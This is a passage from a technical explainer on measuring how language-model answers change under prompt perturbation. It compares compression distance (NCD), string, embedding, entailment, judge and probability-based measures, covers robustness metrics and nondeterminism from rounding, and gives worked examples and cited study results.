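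NCD = (260 − 200) / 210 = 0.286

The second answer takes 210 bytes by itself but adds only 60 to the first, so about 29% of it is new. If the answers had nothing in common, the joint file would take about 410 bytes and NCD would be 1. The joint file should never be smaller than the larger single file, so with these sizes NCD can't fall below (210 − 200)/210, or 0.05.

Other compression distances use the same three sizes. All of them start from the saving, S = C(x) + C(y) − C(xy), which is 150 bytes in this example, and divide it by something different:

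| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Compression-based cosine | 1 − S/√(C(x)·C(y)) | 0.268 |
| NCD | 1 − S/max{ C(x), C(y) } | 0.286 |
| Chen–Li metric | 1 − S/C(xy) | 0.423 |
| Compression-based dissimilarity | 1 − S/(C(x) + C(y)) | 0.634 |

*An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) reports that experiments with different versions give very similar results. But their values aren't interchangeable. The last measure gives about 0.5 for identical texts, so a threshold chosen for NCD would be useless with it.

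### How does a compressor find the repeats?

Most popular compressors, including gzip, descend from a method called LZ77. The compressor reads the text from left to right and searches for the longest match between the text ahead and the text it has already read. When it finds a match, it replaces the matching characters with a reference that gives how far back to go and how many characters to copy.

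If the two answers about the train stand one after the other, the program reaches the second answer with the first still in memory. It can then encode the second answer in three parts:

1. Go back 22 characters and copy 10 ("The train ").
2. Write the six letters "depart".
3. Go back 23 characters and copy 7 ("s at 9.").

Two references and six letters replace 23 characters. Finally, gzip gives common symbols shorter codes than rare ones. The example shows only the principle, because the file format's fixed overhead distorts the result on texts this short.

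The program can copy a passage from anywhere in its memory, so an answer with its paragraphs reordered stays close to the original under NCD, but not under edit distance. But gzip's memory is limited to a window of 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 English words. Hurwitz and colleagues recommend that both texts together fit in the window, since NCD rises towards 1 when they don't. Most chatbot answers are far shorter than this, but long reports and program code may not be.

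Cilibrasi and Vitányi list four conditions that a compressor should meet, apart from small errors that grow with the logarithm of the length:

- **C(xx) = C(x).** A second copy of a text costs nothing.
- **C(xy) ≥ C(x).** Adding text never makes the file smaller.
- **C(xy) = C(yx).** The order of the two texts doesn't matter.
- **C(xy) + C(z) ≤ C(xz) + C(yz).** Going through a third text z saves nothing.

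If a compressor meets the required conditions, normalized compression distance (NCD) lies between 0 and 1 and obeys the triangle inequality, up to small errors. Two perturbed answers that are each within 0.2 of the clean answer are then within about 0.4 of each other. Real compressors meet these conditions only approximately. In Cilibrasi and Vitányi's experiments, gzip and bzip2 sometimes gave values above 1, though they consider an excess of more than 0.1 unlikely. With gzip, the compressed lengths C(xy) and C(yx) can also differ slightly depending on which answer comes first, so a tester should join the answers in the same order each time or average the two results.

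### What recommends NCD?

NCD needs no training, labelled examples or reference answer. It also takes little compute. With 100 clean answers and five perturbed answers for each, a tester compresses 600 single texts and 500 pairs, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

The same program works on any language or file format. Vitányi and colleagues used gzip to compare translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 16 languages, without giving the program any information about the languages. The tree they built from these comparisons broadly separated the European, African and American languages, with some mistakes, such as placing two African languages too close to the American ones. In another test, using the compressor bzip2, NCD correctly grouped a mixture of gene sequences, excerpts from a novel, music files and computer programs.

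These tests checked whether NCD could find which whole documents or genomes belong together, so they are weaker evidence about whether it can measure a small change between two short answers.

The theorem about NID doesn't fully carry over to real compressors either. A compressor such as gzip finds repeated strings and little else, so it would miss the simple rule that connects an image to its negative. Cilibrasi and Vitányi prove a weaker version, whose error depends on how closely the compressor approximates the true complexity.

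To compute NCD, the tester has to choose a compressor and its settings, although supporters often describe the measure as free of parameters. When Hurwitz and colleagues used compression to sort news articles by topic, their best combination of compressor, measure and decision rule was 17 percentage points more accurate than the standard combination of gzip, NCD and the single nearest example. Testers who report an NCD should therefore name the compressor and its compression level.

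A stronger compressor doesn't always give a better distance. Language models can serve as compressors, because a good prediction of the next token allows a shorter code, and they compress text far better than gzip. But Hurwitz and colleagues report that normalized compression distance (NCD) based on language models gives unpredictable results, probably because two texts joined end to end don't resemble the models' training data.

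#### Resistance to noise

In *The Normalized Compression Distance Is Resistant to Noise* (2007), Cebrián, Alfonseca and Ortega studied NCD on files damaged by uniform random noise and found that it still grouped the files well at quite high noise levels.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Information Distortion on Normalized Compression Distance*, Granados, Cebrián and colleagues (2007) tested harsher damage. They took 14 classic books by six authors and replaced whole words with either random characters or asterisks. They then grouped the books by NCD and measured how far apart books by the same author ended up. A perfect grouping would score 14, and the undamaged books scored 18.

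Replacing more words with random characters increased the error, whichever words were replaced. Replacing the most common English words with asterisks left the error about the same, and it fell slightly below 18 when those words made up 80% or 90% of ordinary English usage. Random characters make a file harder to compress because they match nothing earlier in the text, while asterisks make it easier. The common words that the asterisks replaced, such as "the", also reveal little about who wrote a book.

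"Resistant" therefore means that NCD can still identify which texts are most alike, up to a point, even though the distance itself changes. A later thesis, *Analysis and Study on Text Representation to Improve the Accuracy of the Normalized Compression Distance* (Granados Fontecha, 2012), shows that the NCD between a text and itself is 0 and that it rises as random characters replace more of the words in one copy. If a model quotes a misspelled prompt in its answer, the copied typos will raise NCD even when the rest of the answer is the same.

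### Meaning

To compare meanings, a tester needs another model. The simplest method computes the cosine of the angle between the vectors that a sentence-embedding model gives the two answers:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For the made-up vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of values. A cosine near 1 means that the embedding model places the answers close together, but the threshold for "close" differs between models, so the tester has to set it using examples. Tao and colleagues found that embedding models are sensitive to character noise, so typos in the answers can also change the vectors.

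Entailment is a stricter test than cosine similarity. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A classifier trained for this task estimates the probability of entailment in each direction, and the tester counts two answers as equivalent only if both probabilities are high. "The train leaves at 9 from platform 2" entails "The train leaves at 9", but the reverse doesn't hold. If the classifier gives 0.97 for the first direction and 0.08 for the second, the answers are compatible but not equivalent. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show which answer contains more information.

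The third method is to ask a language model, the judge, whether two answers to a question are equivalent. The judge can take the question into account, so it can accept "9" and "The train departs at nine in the morning" as the same answer. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) used Qwen3-8B as a judge at temperature 0 for tens of millions of comparisons on two data-centre graphics processors. This method takes much more computation than NCD, and any error or bias in the judge affects the result.

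### Probabilities

All of these measures compare finished answers. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can also detect shifts too small to change the answer.

Suppose the model answers a yes-or-no question, and the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are P = (0.9, 0.1) after the clean prompt and Q = (0.6, 0.4) after the perturbed prompt. If the model always outputs the most likely answer, it outputs "yes" both times, so every comparison of the answers gives a distance of 0.

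The simplest measure of the shift is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence comes from compression. It is the average number of extra bits per symbol needed to encode data from P with a code designed for Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

In the example, KL(P‖Q) is 0.33 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.45, so the result depends on which prompt comes first. It is also infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that P allows. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

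JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here M = (0.75, 0.25), KL(P‖M) = 0.105 and KL(Q‖M) = 0.078, which gives JS = 0.091. JS is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. With natural logarithms the maximum is 0.693, and some software returns the square root of JS (0.30 in this example). A value is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states which logarithm was used and whether the square root was taken.

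JS at the first token compares only the start of longer answers. A tester can compare later tokens by feeding the same answer to the model after each prompt and averaging JS over the positions. This requires the full next-token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't release.

### From pairs of answers to a score for a prompt

A tester usually runs many perturbed versions of each prompt and needs to combine the results.

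When there is an answer key, a common measure is the performance drop rate, 1 − s′/s, where s is the score on the original prompt and s′ is the average score on its perturbed versions. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out that the rate treats gains and losses very differently. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives 0.875, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7. If the model got the original question wrong and some perturbed versions right, the rate is undefined, and leaving such questions out biases the average.

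They propose Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, divided by π so that it lies between −1 and 1:

h = (2/π) (arcsin √s′ − arcsin √s)

A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives −0.5, and a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives +0.5. Changes of the same size can give different values. A fall from 1.0 to 0.8 gives −0.30, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 gives −0.13.

Averaging the absolute value of h over questions keeps gains and losses from cancelling. For Llama 3 70B on a set of factual questions, Ackerman and colleagues found an average h of −0.04 but an average absolute h of 0.15.

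#### Sensitivity and consistency for classification

In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) define two scores for classification tasks. They had language models rephrase the task description and ran every input with each of the 30 versions, including the original. The same formulas work if a program adds typos instead.

Let p(c) be the probability of class c for one input, averaged over the versions of the prompt. Sensitivity is the entropy of this distribution, divided by its maximum:

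S = −Σ p(c) ln p(c) / ln(number of classes)

The normalized entropy S is 0 if the model always chooses the same class and 1 if it spreads its choices evenly across all classes. Suppose there are three classes, and the model chooses the first for 24 versions of an input and the second for 6. The probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so S = 0.500/1.099 = 0.46. Calculating S doesn't require knowing the correct class.

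Their second score, which they call consistency, compares two different inputs that belong to the same class:

consistency = 1 − TV(p, p′)

If the model chooses the first class for 24 of 30 versions of the prompt with one input and for 18 of 30 with the other, and the second class for the rest, the total variation distance is 0.2 and the consistency score is 0.8. This score compares two inputs from the same class, so it needs labels, whereas consistency in a perturbation test usually means agreement between answers to two versions of one prompt. A high score combined with high sensitivity suggests that the rephrasings cause the same mistakes across a class, which a better prompt might fix.

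Like agreement between answers, low sensitivity doesn't imply accuracy. On a three-class task, the open model Mixtral had a sensitivity of only 0.017 and an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.652 when the prompt included one example per class. With a simpler prompt, its sensitivity was much higher, at 0.203, but its F1 score was also slightly higher, at 0.672.

Sensitivity is more useful for finding weak spots. Errica and colleagues listed the ten inputs on which Llama 3 was most sensitive when sorting questions by type. All ten asked for a date, such as when the telephone was invented. After they added a sentence to the prompt stating that questions about dates belong to the class "Number", correct classifications of these ten questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. They reported the gain on the same questions they had used to devise the fix, so it doesn't show how much the sentence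 would help with new ones.

#### Comparing sets of answers

For open-ended questions there are no fixed classes, but a judge model can create them by grouping equivalent answers. Wu and colleagues collected 30 answers to each original question and 30 to versions with an irrelevant sentence in front. Their score, called cross-contextual consistency, is

C3 = 1 − D(P, P′)

where P and P′ are the distributions of answers under the two conditions and D is a distance between 0 and 1. If 90% of the original answers and 60% of the perturbed ones are "22", and all the others are "612", total variation gives D = 0.3 and C3 = 0.7. In their main tests, they used a different distance, maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of answers within each set with that between the sets. It can give partial credit to answers that are similar but not equivalent.

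C3 separated correct from incorrect answers to arithmetic word problems with an average AUC of 0.917 over 16 models. On high-school statistics questions, the AUC was 0.597, not far above guessing. A stable answer is therefore good evidence that the answer is correct on some tasks, but very little evidence on others.

#### POSIX

The prompt sensitivity index in *POSIX* (Chatterjee and Bhatia, 2024) measures how much the log-likelihood of one response changes when another prompt with the same intent replaces the original, so it doesn't compare two answers. The log-likelihood of a response is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities.

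Suppose a model writes a ten-token response y to prompt x, where ln P(y|x) is −5, and that ln P(y|x′) is −12 for a misspelled version x′ of the prompt. The difference is 7, or 0.7 per token, so each token is on average about half as likely as before (e^−0.7 = 0.50). The response stays fixed and only the prompt changes, so no judge has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. But a large difference doesn't show that the model's answer got worse, since the new prompt may only make a different wording more likely. The method also requires access to the probability of a given response, so Chatterjee and Bhatia tested open models.

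They found that adding even one worked example to the prompt almost always lowered sensitivity, while more parameters or instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) did not necessarily lower it.

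## What do compression and string distances miss?

Edit distance, word overlap and NCD measure how much text two answers share, which can be very different from how much meaning they share. Suppose a model answers "The dose is 5 mg" to the clean prompt, and consider two possible answers to the perturbed prompt:

| Answer to the perturbed prompt | Edit distance | Edit distance divided by length | Jaccard distance between words |
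|---|---|---|---|
| The dose is 50 mg | 1 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Take five milligrams | 13 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The tenfold overdose scores as almost the same answer, while the harmless rewording scores as a very different one. The Jaccard distance is 0.33 for the overdose, and it is also 0.33 between "The train leaves at 9" and "The train departs at 9". It is 0 between "Drug A is safer than drug B" and "Drug B is safer than drug A", because both sentences contain the same words.

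The problem gets worse as answers get longer. One wrong digit in a 1,000-character answer gives a normalized edit distance of 0.001, while rewording a single sentence might give 0.04. NCD has the same weakness, because a wrong digit only breaks up a passage the compressor would otherwise copy whole, which adds a few bytes to a compressed size of several hundred. A threshold low enough to catch the wrong digit would also flag nearly every rewording.

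### Short, long and unequal answers

NCD makes short answers look too similar because a compressed file contains more than the compressed text. Every gzip file has at least 18 bytes of overhead, 10 at the start and 8 at the end. Write c for the size of the compressed text alone and h for the overhead, so that C(x) = c(x) + h. The overhead cancels in the numerator of NCD but stays in the denominator:

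NCD = [ c(xy) − min{ c(x), c(y) } ] / [ max{ c(x), c(y) } + h ]

Take two answers with nothing in common, each with 20 bytes of compressed text. Without overhead, NCD is (40 − 20)/20 = 1. With 18 bytes of overhead, it is (58 − 38)/38 = 20/38 = 0.53, so the two unrelated answers appear to share almost half of their content. The error shrinks as the answers get longer:

| Compressed text in each answer | NCD of unrelated answers, no overhead | With 18 bytes of overhead |
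|---|---|---|
| 20 bytes | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 50 bytes | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 200 bytes | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 bytes | 1.00 | 0.98 |

A model that answers in a few words can appear more stable than one that writes paragraphs, even if both change their answers equally often. A tester can remove most of this error by compressing an empty text with the same program and subtracting its compressed size from all three file sizes.

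Normalized compression distance (NCD) computed with gzip can be too high for long answers because gzip only finds repeated text within the previous 32 kilobytes. If the clean and perturbed answers are identical and 40,000 bytes long, each passage in the second answer is 40,000 bytes after its match in the first, so gzip can't use the match and NCD is close to 1. For two identical answers of 30,000 bytes, NCD would be close to 0.

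A compressor with a larger window, such as LZMA, avoids this. The survey by Hurwitz and colleagues describes two other remedies from malware research, where files are often too long for gzip. Some researchers interleave pieces of the two files so that similar parts are closer together. Others use the Lempel–Ziv Jaccard distance, which collects the set of phrases that a compressor would store for each file and compares the sets by Jaccard overlap. However, two different texts can have the same set of phrases, which makes their distance 0.

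Unequal lengths cause a third error. If one answer contains the whole of the other, NCD is still at least 1 minus the smaller compressed size divided by the larger. In this invented example, x is the clean answer, y is the perturbed answer, and sizes are in bytes:

| What the perturbed answer does | C(x) | C(y) | C(xy) | NCD | Chen–Li metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the clean answer and adds an explanation | 100 | 400 | 400 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
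| Keeps a quarter of the clean answer and replaces the rest | 400 | 400 | 700 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

NCD is the same in both rows because it uses only the larger of two amounts, the new material in y and the new material in x. In both rows, y adds 300 bytes to x, but x adds nothing to y in the first row and 300 bytes in the second. A tester can calculate both amounts from the same three file sizes, as C(xy) − C(x) for y and C(xy) − C(y) for x, and report them separately.

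Added text is common in perturbation tests. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiments, for example, Qwen3-30B often copied out a damaged problem before solving it.

### Does a better compressor give a better distance?

In theory, a better compressor comes closer to Kolmogorov complexity, so it should also give a better distance. Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff (2024) tested this in *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* by turning a small language model, RWKV 169M, into a compressor. They used arithmetic coding, which encodes a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives it. A token with a probability of 1/8 therefore takes three bits.

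They then sorted texts by topic, comparing each one by NCD with a few labelled examples. The table shows compressed size as a share of the original, not counting the size of the language model:

| Compressor | AG News | 20News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 79% | 59% | 82% |
| LZMA | 107% | 69% | 112% |
| RWKV 169M | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| **RWKV's accuracy compared with the ordinary compressors** | higher | about the same | lower |

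RWKV compressed AG News and DBpedia equally well, yet it classified one better than gzip did and the other worse. GPT-2 and OPT, two other small language models, followed the same pattern. LZMA made the short texts larger but classified them about as well as gzip did. Its overhead probably shrinks all the distances by similar amounts, which leaves their order mostly intact.

These tests used only 100 texts per trial and models with fewer than 200 million parameters. In their survey, Hurwitz and colleagues cite a 2025 sequel, *Large Language Models and Normalized Compression Distance*, which included Llama 3. Its subtitle gives the result as "Better compression yet worse accuracy".

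This is probably because NCD depends on how much the first text helps to compress the second, which is different from how well either text compresses alone. A language model uses the information the texts share only if the first text raises the probabilities the model gives to tokens in the second. How the texts are joined can matter more than which compressor is used. In the survey's experiments with images of handwritten digits, combining two images pixel by pixel instead of end to end raised accuracy from 27% to 85%.

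Better compression can still improve accuracy when the algorithm stays the same. Increasing the compression level of the program zstandard from 3 to 15 raised accuracy in 82 of the survey's 110 configurations, though only by 1.6 percentage points on average.

#### Four compressors on chatbot answers

Sorting news by topic is a different task from comparing a chatbot's answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) is more relevant because it uses NCD to measure how differently 38 language models answer open-ended prompts. Its main compressor was PPMd, which predicts each byte from the bytes just before it. Tieman and Markou checked this choice on a small part of the data, with 16 models, 15 prompts and one answer per model to each prompt.

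| Compressor | Rank correlation with PPMd | Average NCD | Comparisons with NCD of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPMd | – | 0.787 | 2.8% |
| gzip | 0.958 | 0.769 | 0.7% |
| LZMA | 0.918 | 0.672 | 0.0% |
| CTW | 0.884 | 0.932 | 38.1% |

The four compressors largely agreed on which pairs of models gave the most similar answers. But their values differed so much that a threshold for one would be useless for another. With a cutoff of 0.85, the average pair of answers would count as similar under gzip but different under CTW, a compressor that also predicts bytes from their context. CTW also separated the pairs poorly, because more than a third of its values were close to the maximum.

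The rank correlations compare averages over several prompts, so they don't show that the compressors would agree about a single pair of answers. A tester can therefore use gzip to compare models, but shouldn't rely on one NCD value to judge one answer.

#### Distance that has nothing to do with wording

NCD also depends on which characters the answers use, whatever their order. By this measure, an answer full of bullet points and asterisks differs from plain prose even if the content is the same. To measure this effect, Tieman and Markou randomly shuffled the bytes of every answer, which kept its length and characters but destroyed its words. They then computed NCD for the shuffled answers and removed the part of the original NCD that these values predicted.

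The correction reversed one of their main results. They wanted to know whether models that write differently also make different mistakes, so they measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks. After they accounted for the models' capability, uncorrected NCD had an average rank correlation of +0.10 with shared mistakes, which suggested that models whose answers differ more share slightly more mistakes. Corrected NCD had a correlation of −0.15, which suggested that they share fewer.

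Both correlations are weak, and the study compares different models rather than clean and perturbed prompts. Still, a tester could use the same shuffling to check whether a rise in NCD reflects more than a change in length or formatting.

### Change is not harm

Even a perfect measure of change wouldn't show whether the new answer is worse. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured how often changed answers were wrong. They flipped bits in a model's cache rather than in its prompt. When many requests begin with the same instructions, the software that runs the model can process those instructions once, store the resulting numbers and reuse them for every request. The researchers flipped single bits in these stored numbers for Qwen3-8B, at 30 random places, and looked at the answers that had been right before the flip:

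| Task | Right answers that changed | Right answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming (MBPP+) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

Programming answers changed about 25 times as often as trivia answers but became wrong about equally often, so counting only changes would exaggerate their relative fragility. This makes sense because a programmer can write the same function in many ways, while a different answer to a trivia question is usually wrong. The rate at which programming answers became wrong is imprecise, since all the newly wrong answers came from four problems, but the upper end of its confidence interval is only 6.2%.

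The trivia figure is probably too high because the scoring program compared each answer with a list of accepted spellings, so it marked "Tamar River" wrong where the list had "Tamar". When the researchers read the answers themselves, the harmful share fell from 59% to 47%. String distances have the same limitation, since they also compare spelling rather than meaning.

Change and harm also tended to occur on different questions. Changes were most common where the model's two leading tokens had nearly equal probabilities at some point in the answer. Harm occurred mainly on questions that the model sometimes got wrong without any bit flip. Yamamoto and Matsuura identified these questions by drawing 16 answers to each question from the undamaged model and looking for any errors. Such questions made up 11% of the trivia set and accounted for all of the harm there. On MMLU-Pro, they made up half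 of the questions and accounted for 95% of the harm. A tester could use the same method before a perturbation test to find the prompts where a change is most likely to matter.

A string distance can miss harmful changes because it treats a harmful sentence like any other added sentence. In a fourth task, the model had instructions to refuse medical questions. In all 12 harmful cases, the answer began with the required refusal but then made a medical claim, such as linking a stiff neck to the user's pillow.

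#### Correct answers with different text

Text can also change a great deal while the answer stays right. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) told models to answer in a telegraphic style, without articles, prepositions and other small words. They used an entailment classifier, in both directions, to compare each answer with the same model's unrestricted answer. For the six models that they didn't classify as reasoning models, 51.9% of all outputs were correct but didn't match the unrestricted answer. When they controlled for length, the share rose to 80.4%.

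The instruction asked for a different style, so some change in the text was inevitable. Two-way entailment also rejects an answer that only leaves out a reasoning step, so the 51.9% includes many answers that a person might accept as equivalent.

As the researchers instead removed more small words from the prompt, accuracy and agreement with the original text fell together. Changed text is therefore a better warning sign when the prompt is damaged than when the model has switched to another style.

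#### When the program can't find the answer

Scoring only the final answer avoids the problem of style, but the tester has to extract that answer from the text. In the MMLU-Pro test, 303 of the 659 harmful results lacked the tag that marks the end of the answer, and the scoring program counted them as wrong. The model may have reasoned correctly in some of these cases.

The same problem can create false gains. On the science and maths part of MMLU, the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B appeared to rise by 35 points when it had to write in the telegraphic style. But the program also found an answer in more of the outputs, 88% instead of 49%. Adeyemi and colleagues therefore excluded such cases from their claims about accuracy gains. Testers who perturb inputs should likewise report how often the program found an answer in each condition.

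### Different measures, different rankings

The choice of measure can also change which model looks most consistent. Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu (2025), in *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs*, asked five models the same 33 questions about computer security several times each. They measured how similar the repeated answers were on four scales from 0 to 100:

| Model | Matching passages | Edit similarity | Jaccard overlap | Cosine similarity |
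|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30.8 | 50.6 | 89.5 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.2 | 46.5 | 89.8 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3 | 14.2 | 33.9 | 85.0 | 81.2 |
| Cohere | 13.3 | 33.4 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini | 10.2 | 32.5 | 86.6 | 82.1 |

GPT-3.5 was the most consistent model by matching passages and edit similarity, while GPT-4o mini was the most consistent by Jaccard overlap and cosine similarity. Gemini was last on the two measures that depend on the order of the text and third on the other two. (The paper's text reverses the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. It also says that Gemini always gives identical answers, which contradicts the scores in its table.)

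These models are obsolete, and some of the differences are too small to matter, but Gemini's scores are what one would expect from a model that uses similar words in a different order each time.

High Jaccard and cosine scores can't show that the facts stay the same, since changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a long answer leaves nearly all the words in place. Patwardhan and colleagues nonetheless interpret high scores as a sign that the facts are unchanged.

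In their test, whether a model passed also depended on how many of the four measures each pair of answers had to meet. At the lowest thresholds, most models passed when one, two or three measures were required, but none passed when all four were. A study that reports only one measure can therefore make the same model look consistent or inconsistent, depending on the measure.

### What do meaning-based measures miss?

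Embedding models and judges can recognize that "Take five milligrams" and "The dose is 5 mg" mean the same, but they make other mistakes.

An embedding model reduces the whole answer to one vector, so changing a single digit or adding a "not" may barely change it. It can also miss broader differences. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models and found that distances from a small embedding model ranged only from 0.16 to 0.39, while NCD ranged from 0.48 to 0.86. After they accounted for capability, the embedding distances had almost no relationship with shared mistakes (rank correlation −0.02). The corrected compression distance did somewhat better, so it contained some information that the embeddings lacked. A larger embedding model might have done better.

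A judge model can accept a wrong answer. Patwardhan and colleagues asked models to explain the CIA triad, which in computer security stands for confidentiality, integrity and availability. OPT, an old model, wrote about the Central Intelligence Agency instead. Four of the six judges rejected this answer, but GPT-3.5 and Cohere accepted it. Cohere credited OPT with explaining all three terms, though none of them appeared in the answer.

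Judges may also accept errors that they avoid in their own answers. When OPT answered that it would open an unexpected email attachment, only GPT-4o mini marked this wrong. Gemini, GPT-3.5, Cohere and Llama 3 all accepted it, although each had warned of the risk when answering the same question. Current models probably misjudge answers this way less often. But a judge that fills in what an answer should have contained is a particular problem in a perturbation test, because it can hide the damage the test is meant to find.

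### Surface distances as cheap detectors of change

Despite these faults, string and compression distances are useful for deciding which answers need a closer look. If two answers are identical, the tester doesn't need a judge to know that nothing changed. The distances also take almost no compute and always give the same result for the same two texts, whereas a judge model's verdicts can change when its provider updates it.

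How well surface distance indicates harm depends on the task. In the bit-flip study, about half of the changed trivia answers were wrong, so comparing strings would find most of the damage with few false alarms. Only about one in 40 changes to programs did harm, so running both versions on the same test cases is a better check there.

For longer answers, a tester can combine several checks:

1. Set aside the pairs of identical answers.
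2. Extract numbers, units, names and negations from the other pairs and compare them, after converting "five milligrams" to "5 mg".
3. Use a surface distance to put the pairs in order, and send those with the largest distances to a judge or a person first.
4. Send a random sample of the pairs with small distances as well, to estimate how many harmful changes the earlier steps missed.

The second step catches the change from 5 mg to 50 mg, which edit distance ranks among the least important. It won't catch "Drug A is safer than drug B" turning into "Drug B is safer than drug A", because both sentences contain the same names. The tester therefore still needs the random sample.

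## How can the effect of corruption be told from ordinary variation?

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester can't attribute the whole distance between answers to a clean and a perturbed prompt to the corruption. Suppose that distance is 0.47 on average, and the average distance between two answers to the clean prompt is 0.42. The 0.42 is baseline variation, so the effect of the corruption is the remaining 0.05.

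### Why does the same prompt give different answers?

Random sampling is one cause of this variation. Setting the temperature to 0 turns sampling off, but answers can still differ because of rounding.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078, the next number after 1.0 that BF16 can store. Adding them to 1.0 one at a time leaves 1.0, because each is too small to change the rounded total.

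A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes how the software splits up its sums, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), considers this the main reason public services give varying answers. When the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times, standard software produced 80 different answers, according to the forum summary *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Software that adds in the same order at every batch size produced only one.

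Rounding changes a token only when two candidates are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 next-token predictions by a small Qwen2.5 model when the text was run alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases (0.19%), and in all of them the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart. Running the same text alone twice changed nothing.

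The effect of batching also depended on the length of the text. With 512 tokens, batching made no difference at any batch size tested, while with 384 tokens it made a difference at batch sizes of 8 and 16 but not 32. A typo usually changes the number of tokens, so on a given machine a clean prompt could show no baseline variation while its perturbed version shows some. A tester should therefore run both prompts several times.

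### How does one token change a whole answer?

If each token has a 0.19% chance of changing, and the changes are independent, a 300-token answer has a 43% chance of containing at least one changed token (1 − 0.9981³⁰⁰). Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed some part of 53.8% of the answers in a test on school maths problems.

One changed token can make the rest of the answer diverge. msuiche's *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that the answers in the Thinking Machines experiment were identical for 102 tokens before they diverged. If two 1,000-token answers diverge at that point, about 90% of their text can differ even if they reach the same conclusion. Edit distance, word overlap and NCD all count these differences in wording, so baseline variation tends to be larger for long answers.

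Ordinary variation can be large in models that write long chains of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. On 500 maths problems, more than 90% of the answers diverged in BF16, a 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format. On 30 harder problems in BF16, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 settings, and the standard deviation of answer length for each problem averaged about 9,200 tokens.

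In one answer, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run. In another run they were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model continued with "have" instead of "know".

### When does rounding error outweigh a real change?

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied how large an input change has to be before its effect exceeds that of rounding. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on general-knowledge questions and harmful requests. Instead of editing the text, they took x, the vectors that represent the prompt, and added a change of size ε in a direction v. They then measured how far the model's final internal vector f moved, relative to the size of the change:

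D(ε, v) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

With exact arithmetic and a small ε, D would depend on the direction but hardly on ε. By varying ε, they identified three regimes:

| Regime | What happens to the final vector | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant output | It stays identical to the last bit | Most of the smallest steps had no effect |
| Output driven by rounding error | It jumps unpredictably | At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, very different directions gave similar values of D |
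| Output driven by the real input change | It moves as the theory predicts | At ε = 0.1, the directions that should matter most had the largest effect |

The boundaries depend on the prompt and the number format. They occur at larger changes in BF16 and at smaller changes in a 64-bit format, but the pattern remains in both.

In the middle regime, which Islam and colleagues call "chaotic", the jumps are large only relative to the tiny input changes. In their main tests, the final vector never moved by more than 0.015. Such a movement matters when two tokens are almost tied. When they constructed a near-tie and tested a grid of inputs spaced 10⁻¹⁰ apart, the winning token differed in about 16% of neighbouring pairs.

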